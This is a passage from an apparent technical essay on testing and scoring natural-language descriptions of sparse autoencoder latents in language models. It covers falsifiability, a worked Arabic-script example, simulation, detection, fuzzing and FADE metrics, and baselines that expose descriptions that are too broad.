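They illustrate the difference with three explanations of the seasons, adapted from the physicist David Deutsch. The first is that the seasons change when Zeus feels like it, which no weather could disprove. The second is the Greek myth of Demeter, in which winter comes when her daughter visits the underworld and Demeter grieves. This falsely predicts that winter comes everywhere at once. The myth is also easy to vary, since other gods with other quarrels would explain the same facts. The third is the tilt of the Earth's axis,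 which correctly predicts opposite seasons in Greece and Australia. Nobody can change the details of this explanation much without losing that prediction.

Several of the virtues have mathematical definitions. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation $E$ gives to the data its author already had, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that arrive later. For a latent, this is the difference between fitting the examples that the explainer read and predicting firings on held-out text. Precision, in a different sense from the share of predicted firings that are real, is

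$$\mathrm{Prec}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log P(x \mid E)\big]$$

where the average is over the data $x$ that one would expect if the explanation were true. It is high when the explanation concentrates its predictions on a few outcomes. For example, a description that gives even odds of firing on every token has a precision of −1 bit per token. A description that is 99 percent sure about every token has a precision of about −0.08 bits, but it also takes a larger risk. Each wrong prediction costs it 6.6 bits of log-likelihood, and the noncommittal description never loses more than 1.

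Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

$$\mathrm{hv}(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. An exception added to a description makes it longer, so the exception has to improve the fit by more than the added complexity. This guards against a common way of saving a bad description, which is to add a clause for each passage that it got wrong.

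The framework is an argument and has no experiment showing that descriptions with these virtues do better on new text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that sparse autoencoders give falsifiable explanations and predictions beyond the training data, but that the explanations may be ad hoc. Some latents have little effect on the language model's output, so their activations are something like free parameters. A description of such a latent may predict its activations perfectly without explaining anything the model does, which is one reason to also state a predicted effect on the output.

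### Latents that may have no short description

A possible objection is that requiring testable descriptions favors features people already have words for. A latent might track something real in the model that has no short description in English. Researchers who insist on a short, testable phrase may discard the latent or give it a misleading name.

Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structures recur across models with different architectures and training, and that they systematically affect the models' behavior even though people can't fully understand the associations behind them. A model also may not represent each thing with its own direction. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an online essay, says there is good support for the claim that models represent many features as single directions, but that it is much more speculative to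 claim they represent nearly all features this way. For example, if a model tracks the number of characters in the current line with a set of directions that shade into one another, one latent might fire only between about 35 and 45 characters. That description is short, but someone who looked only at that latent would struggle to find it.

The objection seems right about which latents may exist, but falsifiability only limits what people claim about them. A long description can still be testable. The description of the neuron that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests and two other things is clumsy, but it rules out a great deal. Even when no description works, researchers can test whether a similar latent appears in another model, or whether changing the latent has a repeatable effect, without naming it.

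The opposite mistake is to treat an artifact as something too subtle for words. *DECODE* gives the example of two latents that might fire on arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms, with no visible difference between them. Bricken's team saw something similar when they shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the autoencoder's latents fired on a single token, and some of the others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of LaTeX or computer code. A trained model could contain latents like these too. If every description of a latent fails, the latent could be meaningless or just hard to describe.

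### A form for descriptions

Writing a description as a set of answers instead of a single phrase can make it testable, and some researchers already have their explainers produce structured descriptions. The form below has seven fields, with the right-hand column filled in for the latent that Bricken and colleagues named "Arabic script" (latent 3450 in their main autoencoder). They didn't use such a form, and having their results at hand made these entries easy to write.

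| Field | Question | Entry for latent 3450 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What makes it fire? | Text in Arabic script, in any language |
| Place | On which tokens? | On the Arabic tokens themselves; if a character takes up two tokens, on the second |
| Exclusions | What similar text leaves it at zero? | Hebrew, Cyrillic and other scripts; Arabic names in Latin letters |
| Strength | What do high and low activations mean? | Above 5, almost certainly Arabic script; near zero, much less certain |
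| Output | What does a higher activation make more likely? | Arabic characters, and tokens that hold parts of them |
| Rivals | What else fits the examples? | Any non-Latin script; the Arabic language only; one particular token |
| Refutation | What result would rule this description out? | More than a tenth of firings above 5 are on other scripts, or removing the latent doesn't hurt the prediction of Arabic text |

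The place field is easy to overlook. Paulo and colleagues report a latent whose description mentions URLs with query parameters. A scorer was right 97 percent of the time when it only had to judge whether marked tokens fit the description. When it had to predict the activation at every token, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with the real activations, because the description doesn't say which part of the URL matters.

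The output field has to be separate because a latent's effect often differs in meaning from its trigger. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) described the triggers and effects of latents from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma models. The two differed in meaning for 70.7 percent of the latents that had reliable descriptions of both. A single label for both is therefore likely to be wrong about one of them.

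A tester uses the rivals and exclusions to decide which texts to look for or write. "Any non-Latin script" is a rival here, so the test needs Hebrew and Russian as well as English. The refutation field has to be complete before the test begins. The table's threshold of a tenth is arbitrary, but setting it in advance stops people from deciding afterwards that a bad result was good enough.

### The Arabic-script latent, field by field

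Bricken and colleagues turned "Arabic script" into a test that a computer can run on every token. For a string of text $s$, they calculate

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. The score is positive if $s$ is more probable in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole. Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, keeps Arabic script in blocks of its own, which makes the probabilities easy to estimate:

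- If every character in $s$ is from an Arabic block, $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ is 1.
- If any character is from elsewhere, it is $10^{-10}$.
- If $s$ is a single token that holds only part of a character, it is the share of that token's occurrences that belong to Arabic script.

Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, so $P(\text{Arabic})$ is 0.0013. With natural logarithms, a purely Arabic string scores $\log(1/0.0013)$, or about 6.6. A string containing an English letter scores about −16, and a partial character that belongs to Arabic script half the time scores about 6.0. Because a latent may also respond to earlier tokens, a token's score is the highest among strings of different lengths that end at that token.

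Arabic script accounts for 81 percent of the latent's firings, about 620 times its share of the training text. Only a quarter of the weakest firings are on Arabic, but that is still about 190 times the rate expected by chance. Bricken's team suggest that weak activations may be inconsistent if a latent's direction is at a slight angle to the ideal one. Weak firings matter less in this one-layer model because a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. When the team weighted each firing by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic text.

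The test is also imperfect. It counts punctuation as non-Arabic because other scripts use the same marks, so some of the remaining 19 percent may be commas and full stops within Arabic sentences. The team had a similar problem with a latent for DNA sequences. Their test matched only unbroken strings of A, C, G and T, while the latent also fired on sequences with spaces in them. In all but two of the disagreements they examined, the latent had fired on DNA that the test was too strict to count. When a prediction fails, it is therefore worth reading the failures before giving up the description, but a revised test needs to be run on new text.

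The latent's firings count against three rival descriptions. Of its firings above an activation of 5, 98 percent are on Arabic script. If it responded to any non-Latin script, Russian, Hebrew and Korean would make up a large share of these. It also fires on Farsi and Urdu, so it doesn't respond to the Arabic language alone. It is unlikely to be detecting one particular token, because the tokenizer often splits an Arabic character in two, and the latent typically fires on the second piece. Many characters share the same first piece, but another latent, 3399, fires on that.

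The rival description about non-Latin scripts would have been a good description of the neuron whose activations correlate most with the latent's. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. When the team searched for neurons with Arabic script among their top 20 examples, they found only one, and just one of its 20 examples contained Arabic.

**Missed text.** The form predicts that the latent will fire on all Arabic text, but in a random sample it failed to fire on the prefix "al-" five times. Latent 3134 covered all five cases. The team don't report what share of Arabic tokens the latent misses, but they give a correlation of 0.74 between its activation and the Arabic score over 40 million tokens. If both were on-off signals for something this rare, the correlation would be close to the square root of the description's precision times its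 recall. With a recall of 0.81, the precision would be $0.74^2/0.81$, or about 0.68, so the latent would miss about a third of Arabic tokens. This estimate is rough because the real activations vary in strength.

The obvious repair is to change the description to "Arabic script except the prefix al-". Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Samuel Schindler, call a repair ad hoc if it explains the awkward data but nothing else we know gives a reason to expect it. This repair isn't ad hoc, because autoencoders often divide a subject among several latents, and here the team can identify latent 3134 as the one that covers "al-". The repair also makes a new prediction, that latent 3134 will fire on "al-" in other texts.

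It is less clear whether five misses are enough to justify the longer description. Suppose the original description gives each miss a probability of 0.1 and the repaired one gives each 0.9. The repair gains $5 \log_2 9$, or about 16 bits. If the exception takes 20 bits to state, it isn't worth adding yet. With fifty misses the gain would be 158 bits, and "al-" is so common in Arabic that a slightly larger sample should be enough to decide whether to add the exception.

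**Output.** The team first multiplied the latent's direction by the model's output weights to estimate how much the latent raises or lowers each possible next token. Most tokens have values near zero. A small separate group of Arabic characters and tokens containing parts of them has much higher values. This estimate could exaggerate the latent's role. For example, the weights might be too small to matter at real activations, or the latent might fire only where other latents have already made those tokens very unlikely.

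The team set the latent to zero on real Arabic text, and the results count against both possibilities. The model's predictions got worse whether the latent had been firing strongly or at about half that strength, and they worsened more where the activation was higher. Predictions improved only for punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. These results agree with the description's output field and do not meet its condition for refutation.

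Bricken's team trained another one-layer model on the same text from a different random starting point, then trained an autoencoder on that model. Over about 41 million tokens, the new latent whose activations best matched those of latent 3450 was latent 1334, with a correlation of 0.91. It also responds to Arabic script, and removing it has similar effects, but it fires weakly on other text less often than the original does. The original latent is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The match could in principle reflect the shared text rather than the models, but the autoencoder trained on the shuffled model counts against that, because it had the same text and produced much less structure.

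Bricken and colleagues say they chose this latent and a few others because these are easy to analyze. They note that a program that recognizes text about fantasy games, for example, would be difficult to write. For most latents, a person or a language model has to read the description and judge whether each passage fits.

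## Scoring a description on text it was not written from

Held-out text, which the explainer hasn't seen, can show whether a description predicts anything. A scorer, usually another language model, gets the description and the text without the activations and predicts where the latent fires. The score measures how well these predictions match the activations the pipeline has already recorded. Researchers give scorers several kinds of task, and the choice of task matters a great deal, as it did for the description of URLs with query parameters.

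### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the oldest of these tasks at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 describe individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. A scorer then went through new passages with the description and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. This is called simulation, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $s_t$:

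$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $t$ runs over the tokens, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages. The score is 1 if the actual and predicted activations rise and fall together, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change the score. Suppose a latent fires only on "stop" in "Please don't stop the music". Predicting a firing on "stop" alone scores 1, while predicting equal firings on "don't" and "stop" scores 0.61.

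In simulation, a description scores higher if it specifies exactly which tokens activate the latent and how strongly. But predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually simulate only a few passages, some with the strongest firings and some chosen at random. Weak firings therefore have little effect on the score. Passages that resemble the firing examples but don't activate the latent also have little effect, because a random sample rarely contains any.

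The vast majority of the first descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did, according to a reposted summary, AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024). OpenAI's announcement of the work, *language models can explain neurons in language models*, notes that even a high-scoring description could do very poorly on a different kind of text, since it only describes a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions more strictly, checking whether each neuron fires on all the strings that refer to the named concept and on no others. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates.

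### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues instead treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier of whether a latent fires. A latent is at zero on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires. A scorer that can predict this captures most of what simulation measures.

In **detection**, the scorer reads five passages at a time, in random order, and labels each one 1 if it predicts that the latent fires anywhere in the passage, or 0 if not. The main test uses 100 passages with firings, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 without. The score is the share of correct labels. Because the scorer doesn't have to identify the token where the latent fires, a description can score well if it gives the right kind of passage but the wrong activating word.

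**Fuzzing** tests a description on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked by double angle brackets and decides whether every marked token fits the description. In EleutherAI's first version, the latent fires in every passage. Each decile supplies five passages with the correct tokens marked and two with randomly chosen non-firing tokens marked, as many as typically fire in a passage. A description that identifies the right words can therefore score well even if it omits the context in which those words activate the latent.

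One latent in Gemma 2 9B shows how fuzzing and detection scores can differ. Its description refers to verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The description scores 0.90 on fuzzing, because the latent does fire on words such as "is" in "This is needed because", but it scores 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer rejected many passages on which the latent fires and accepted others that contain "is" but don't activate it. The description identifies the tokens but gives too little detail about where they have to occur.

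When EleutherAI's researchers looked at fuzzing on individual latents in 2024, they found that the scorer completely failed to recognize the wrongly marked passages. They suspected the task was too hard for the model. A fuzzing score is therefore more informative if it comes with separate accuracies for correctly and wrongly marked passages.

### Surprisal and embedding

Two other methods don't ask a scorer for an answer at all.

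**Surprisal** uses the fact that a language model gives every passage a probability. If a description is good, reading it first should make a passage on which the latent fires less surprising. For each passage $x$, Paulo and colleagues calculate

$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $z$ is the description and $\tilde{z}$ is a stock phrase, "Various unrelated sentences". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passage about bank branches has a log-probability of −60 after the description "banking and financial institutions" and −66 after the stock phrase. Its value is 6. A recipe might go from −69 to −70 and get −1. The description's score is the probability that a random firing passage has a higher value than a random non-firing one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

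**Embedding** works like a search engine, with the description as the query. It is like Paulo and Belrose's embedding method, but compares each passage with the description instead of with other passages. The cosine similarity between passage and description replaces $v(x)$, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for surprisal. Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion gave about the same scores.

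Both methods give higher scores to descriptions that share a subject with the passage. For example, one latent fires on "plus" in sentences such as "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation", and its description is about logical operators and conjunctions. The description scores 0.73 on simulation because the scorer identifies "plus", but only 0.43 on embedding because a sentence about installation costs isn't similar to a description of conjunctions. Another description, of words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scores 0.74 on embedding because most of the passages where its latent fires mention motion. It scores only 0.04 on simulation because the scorer predicts activation on the wrong words.

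### Cost and agreement

Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 latents on 100 passages each:

| Method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding would cost about $50 with a small embedding model. The cheaper form of simulation requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt, and companies that sell access to the leading closed models don't provide them. Researchers who use these models have to pay for the token-by-token form, which costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

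The methods only partly agree. The table gives the rank correlations between them across 800 descriptions. The last column compares each method with human ratings of 81 descriptions on about 700 passages.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
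| Embedding | | | | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | | | | | 0.34 |

Simulation and fuzzing mostly measure whether a description identifies the right tokens, while embedding and surprisal mostly measure whether it identifies the right passages. Detection falls between the two groups. The human ratings favor the token-based methods, because the top mark on their four-point scale was for a description that fits the activation of the tokens. With only 81 descriptions, the gap between 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection could also be due to chance, though the much lower figures for embedding and surprisal probably aren't.

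In the main tests, half the descriptions had a detection score between 0.63 and 0.85 and a fuzzing score between 0.67 and 0.86. The median embedding score was 0.67. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features scored well above descriptions of neurons, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons at each token. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one scoring method where possible. This seems right because disagreements between the scores show what is wrong with a description, though using several methods doesn't protect against an error they all share.

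### A description that is five times too broad

EleutherAI's researchers discuss a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Bills and colleagues had earlier credited their teammate Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were too broad. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 windows. The latent fires in 100 of them, and the word "stop" occurs in 500, including those 100. The description "the word stop" predicts 500 firings. These include all 100 real firings, so its recall is 100 percent, but the other 400 are false, so its precision is 20 percent.

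Suppose the detection test has the 100 firing windows and 100 random windows in which the latent doesn't fire. The random windows are drawn from 999,900, of which 400 (about 0.04 percent) contain "stop", so there is a 96 percent chance that none of the 100 contains the word. In that case, the scorer accepts all the firing windows and rejects all the others, and the description gets a perfect score.

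By contrast, the description "the word stop after don't" would be too narrow if 60 of the 100 firings followed "don't" and the rest followed "won't".

| Description | Precision | Recall | Expected detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "stop" | 20% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 60% | 0.80 |

The narrow description is never wrong when it predicts that the feature fires, while the broad one is wrong four times out of five. The broad description still gets a higher score on the test than the narrow one, and the same score as the correct description.

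The broad description also passes under fuzzing and simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer accepts "stop" when it is marked and rejects a marked random word. In simulation, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is close to 1 on a sample of a few strong firings and a few random windows. Over the whole corpus the correlation would be about 0.45, the square root of 0.20, but nobody runs simulation on a whole corpus. Balanced accuracy would still be 0.9998 over the whole corpus.

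The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of windows in which the latent fires. If this share is $\pi$, the recall is $R$, and the description wrongly predicts a firing in a share $F$ of the other windows, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

With $\pi = 0.0001$, $R = 1$ and $F = 0.0004$, the precision is 0.2. A description of a rare latent is precise only if $F$ is tiny, and a small test can't measure so low a rate. If a scorer makes no mistakes on 100 random windows, the 95 percent upper bound on $F$ is still about 3 percent, so the precision could be as low as 0.3 percent. It would take about 2,500 random windows to expect a single "stop" among them, and about 7,500 to have a 95 percent chance of at least one.

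Paulo and colleagues say that most latents fire on less than 0.1 percent of their data. As a result, they say, random passages where a latent doesn't fire can't show whether it responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context. A better test would include hard negatives, meaning passages that contain the word in other contexts, such as "the bus stop" and "please stop" for the word "stop".

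### SAEBench and the score for always answering "no"

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use a form of detection to compare whole autoencoders. Their benchmark has eight measures, and they applied it to more than 200 autoencoders. For the one that concerns descriptions, GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, describes 1,000 latents and then judges 14 unlabeled sequences for each:

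- 10 random sequences
- 2 sequences with the strongest firings
- 2 sequences drawn with probability proportional to their activation

The score is plain accuracy. Assuming the latent is at zero on the random sequences, a scorer that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14 right, or 0.71, without any description. A score of 0.75 is only slightly above that baseline.

Very different results can also have the same accuracy. One scorer might recognize only one of the four firing sequences with no false alarms, while another recognizes all four but wrongly accepts three random ones. Both are right on 11 of 14 sequences, or 79 percent, but their balanced accuracies are 0.63 and 0.85. EleutherAI's fuzzing test has the opposite imbalance, with 50 correctly marked passages and 20 wrongly marked ones, but it reports balanced accuracy, which corrects for this.

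With 14 sequences, each answer is worth 7 percentage points, and the score of a single latent has a standard error of about 12 points. This matters little for the benchmark, which averages over 1,000 latents, but it makes individual scores a poor basis for choosing which latents to trust. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers using automated scoring of descriptions have struggled to find significant differences between types of autoencoder. The types may be similar, but a test with random negatives and a floor of 71 percent would make them look similar even if they were not.

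### Grading the match at each activation level

A single score can hide the fact that a description fits strong firings better than weak ones. Templeton and colleagues could see this in the ratings that Claude 3 Opus gave to the firings of four latents. The scale, paraphrased here, runs from 0 to 3:

| Rating | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage, compared with ordinary internet text |
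| 1 | Related only vaguely, or to a part of the passage away from the marked text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the marked text, or related to the text around it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the marked text |

They then plotted how often each rating occurred at each level of activation. The strongest firings all matched their descriptions closely, and the match got worse as the activation fell. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A latent for transit infrastructure fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

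Templeton's team suggests several reasons why a latent may fire weakly on text that doesn't fit its description well. The model may use the strength of an activation to represent confidence, or the latent may fire strongly on central cases and weakly on related ideas. The autoencoder may separate features imperfectly, or overlapping directions may interfere with each other. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. The team isn't very worried about the weak activations, because strong ones affect the model's behavior most, and setting weak ones to zero can make latents more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

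*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online response, is more critical. It points out that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires mostly on text unrelated to the bridge, so a name taken from the strongest examples gives false confidence. Both views can be right, because strong firings are a minority. The name is good enough for steering the model with very high activations, but a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the latent was above zero would raise mostly false alarms.

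Since Claude 3 Opus rated only examples where the latent fired, this scale doesn't lower the score of a description that is too broad. In the invented example, "the word stop" would get a 3 every time. The researchers chose the four latents for being easy to interpret, but they also applied the scale to random latents and to random neurons from the previous layer. The latents' activations matched their descriptions significantly better than the neurons' did.

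### Reading a low score

A description may score low because it is bad, because the latent does not respond to any coherent thing, or because the scorer is too weak to apply a good description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides four measures that help separate these causes. Three concern what activates the latent, and the fourth, faithfulness, concerns the effect of changing the latent.

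**Clarity** starts from the description. A language model writes passages that fit it, and the latent's activations on these passages, $a_c$, are compared with its activations on random natural text, $a_n$:

$$G = \big|\,2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

The probability is the share of pairs in which the written passage has the higher activation. Ties count as half, because otherwise a latent that stayed at zero on every passage would get a perfect score. **Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural passages from high and low activation levels. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the description, from 0 to 2, and the unclear middle group is left out.

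**Purity** uses those ratings too, but it is stricter about strong firings on unrelated text. It ranks the passages by activation and calculates the average precision

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall of a detector that accepts every passage down to rank $j$. For example, if three passages fit the description and they rank first, second and fifth, purity is $(1 + 1 + 3/5)/3$, or 0.87. These measures have spread beyond the original paper. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes latents in a structured language, uses them alongside detection.

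Puri and colleagues give four cases in which the measures come apart:

| What the latent fires on | Low measures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Under someone's belt", described as "belt" | Clarity | The description leaves out the context |
| "Each", and many unrelated words | Clarity and purity | The latent is only partly about "each" |
| The described concept and other things | Purity | The latent is polysemantic |
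| Something much narrower than the description | Responsiveness and purity | The description is far too broad |

The belt latent has the same problem as the invented "stop" latent. Natural passages that mention a belt are rare, and those in the test are mostly there because the latent fires on them, so responsiveness and purity are high. Clarity is low because a language model asked to write about belts will write about trousers. If a model used "stop" in its passages the way the invented corpus does, only a fifth of them would activate the "stop" latent, and clarity would be 0.2. The description in the last row is broad enough to fit much ordinary text, so even natural passages show that it fits its latent poorly.

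Clarity has its own weakness. EleutherAI's researchers also had a model write passages from descriptions, and for many descriptions, none of the passages activated the latent. They note that a model given "the word stop" might write only sentences with "don't", which would make the description look better than it is.

Low purity alone doesn't show that a latent is polysemantic. The description "the word stop after don't" would also have low purity, because the latent fires just as strongly after "won't". An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by reading the strong firings that the description doesn't cover. If they are closely related to the ones it covers, the description should be widened. If they are unrelated, the latent probably responds to several things. The intruder test helps here because it doesn't need a description. When an evaluator finds the intruder easily but the description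 scores badly, the problem is more likely to be the description than the latent.

Another check is to keep the latents and change only the descriptions, which Puri's team did for an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia's descriptions averaged 0.43 for clarity and 0.60 for purity. New descriptions written with a better prompt averaged 0.57 and 0.69, so the low scores came at least partly from the old descriptions rather than the latents.

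With about 65,000 latents, the new descriptions reached only 0.46 for clarity and 0.66 for purity. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger autoencoders score higher. The studies used different models and explainers, but their different tests may also explain part of the disagreement. Larger autoencoders tend to have rarer, more specific latents. Text that activates these latents is easy to tell apart from random text, which raises detection scores. But the latents are hard to describe precisely enough to write a passage that activates them, which lowers clarity.

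A high simulation score doesn't guarantee that a description will do well on other measures either. Puri and colleagues examined the 10% of neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B with the highest simulation scores. These descriptions scored only slightly above average on clarity and responsiveness, and below average on purity.

To help judge how much a weak scorer matters, the table shows how often each of the other models gave the same rating as GPT-4o.

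| Model | Where GPT-4o saw no match | Where GPT-4o saw a clear match |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 79% |

The smallest model is clearly useless as a scorer, even though GPT-4o's ratings are not ground truth, and Puri's team advise against using anything smaller than the 8B model. GPT-4o mini, which judges the sequences in SAEBench, misses about a fifth of the clear matches. If it made errors at these rates on SAEBench's 14 sequences, a perfect description would score about 0.89.

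Stronger scorers cost more, so it makes sense to use one only on a sample of the latents that scored badly. If their scores rise a lot, the first scorer was the problem. EleutherAI found that large and small scorers tend to rank descriptions similarly even though their scores differ, so the sample could also help correct the cheaper scores. A latent like "Arabic script" is also useful for checking a scorer, because a program can label every token correctly and any error must be the scorer's.

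Some latents score badly even with a strong scorer and several attempts at a description. Paulo and colleagues found one with a detection score of 0.6 that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires in no simple pattern across inputs. Intervention scoring suits it better because that method tests a description against the latent's effect on the output.

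## Baselines that show whether a score reflects the description

A high score, like a low one, can have several causes. The description may be right, but the test items may give away their answers, or the test may be so easy that a much worse description would pass. Researchers can find out which by changing one part of the procedure at a time and scoring again. If the score barely changes, it didn't depend much on that part.

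| Change | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|
| Another latent's description replaces the real one | The score doesn't depend on this description |
| The description becomes broader or narrower | The score can't detect that kind of error |
| A fixed rule replaces the scorer | The test items give away their answers |
| Random weights replace those of the language model | The score doesn't show that the model learned anything |
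| Random values replace part of the autoencoder | The score doesn't show that training the autoencoder found the model's features |

### Swapping the description

The simplest control keeps the test passages but shuffles the descriptions among the latents, so the scorer judges each latent's passages by another latent's description. If the score reflects the description, it should then fall to chance. In Chen's detection test on 50 GPT-2 latents, accuracy fell from 0.803 with the real descriptions to 0.504, roughly chance, with shuffled ones. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

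The result can be quite different for a scorer trained on this kind of data. Chen trained a small model on examples from Neuronpedia to predict firings from a description and a passage. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 with the real activations of new latents, and shuffling the descriptions reduced this to 31 percent of its value. A copy trained without descriptions reached 0.438, so most of the score was available from the passages alone.

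This control is easy to pass. In the invented example from the previous section, the description "the word stop" got a perfect detection score although it was five times too broad. A description of banking terms would score about 0.5 on the same passages, so "the word stop" passes. Shuffling can show that a description carries some information about its latent, but not that it has the right breadth.

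### Damaging the description

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two checks for that problem. They test the metric, the formula that turns predictions into a score, rather than any particular description. In the paper's example, a neuron that fires on pets is tested on pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, and "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, so neither recall nor precision alone can identify "pet" as the right description. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. It can identify "pet", which is the only description to get a perfect 1.

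The two checks generalize this example. The missing labels test starts from the correct predictions and deletes half of the predicted firings at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds false firings at random until the number of predicted firings doubles, to imitate a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues pass a metric if the score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of units, both in idealized cases and on real units from vision and language models.

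The arithmetic is simple for an ideal latent that fires on one token in a thousand and starts with a perfect description:

| Metric | Half the firings deleted | Firings doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

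Balanced accuracy hardly changes when half of the predicted firings are false. In the extra labels test, it fell for only 54 percent of real units. Five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The other metrics failed mostly because units fire rarely. For idealized units that fire on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric except recall could detect the extra labels, but most sparse autoencoder latents fire far less often.

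Correlation passes only if the sample is representative. When Oikarinen's team drew half the sample from the strongest 0.2 percent of activations and half at random, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60 percent of real units. Simulation scores usually come from samples like this. The researchers think this is why OpenAI's best-scoring neuron descriptions later did badly in a stricter test.

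For the same reason, switching from balanced accuracy to F1 improves detection scoring only if the sample contains enough of the passages on which a broad description fails. On the test that "the word stop" passed, its F1 would also be 1.

Tests that use newly written passages have the opposite bias. A language model given the description "the word stop after don't" writes only passages of that kind, and the latent fires on all of them. The description would get a perfect clarity score in the FADE framework even though it omits that the latent also fires after "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying only on generated text.

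They also checked the metrics on units whose meaning they already knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80, and correlation on the half-strong, half-random sample scored 0.66.

Anyone with a scoring pipeline can run a version of these checks by writing a broader and a narrower description of the same latent and scoring all three on the same passages. Oikarinen's team replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. If the broader description scores as well as the original, the score is not evidence that the original is narrow enough, though the original may still be right. The tests are only a minimum requirement, so a metric can pass both and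 still be unreliable for other reasons.

### Rules that never read the description

Even a good metric doesn't help if the scorer can get the answers from how the test was built. To measure this, Chen replaced the scorer with rules that use neither the description nor the words of the passage.

The main experiment used 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 latents. In fuzzing, the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Each run has 20 passages in which the latent fires and five in which it doesn't. The pipeline makes them as follows:

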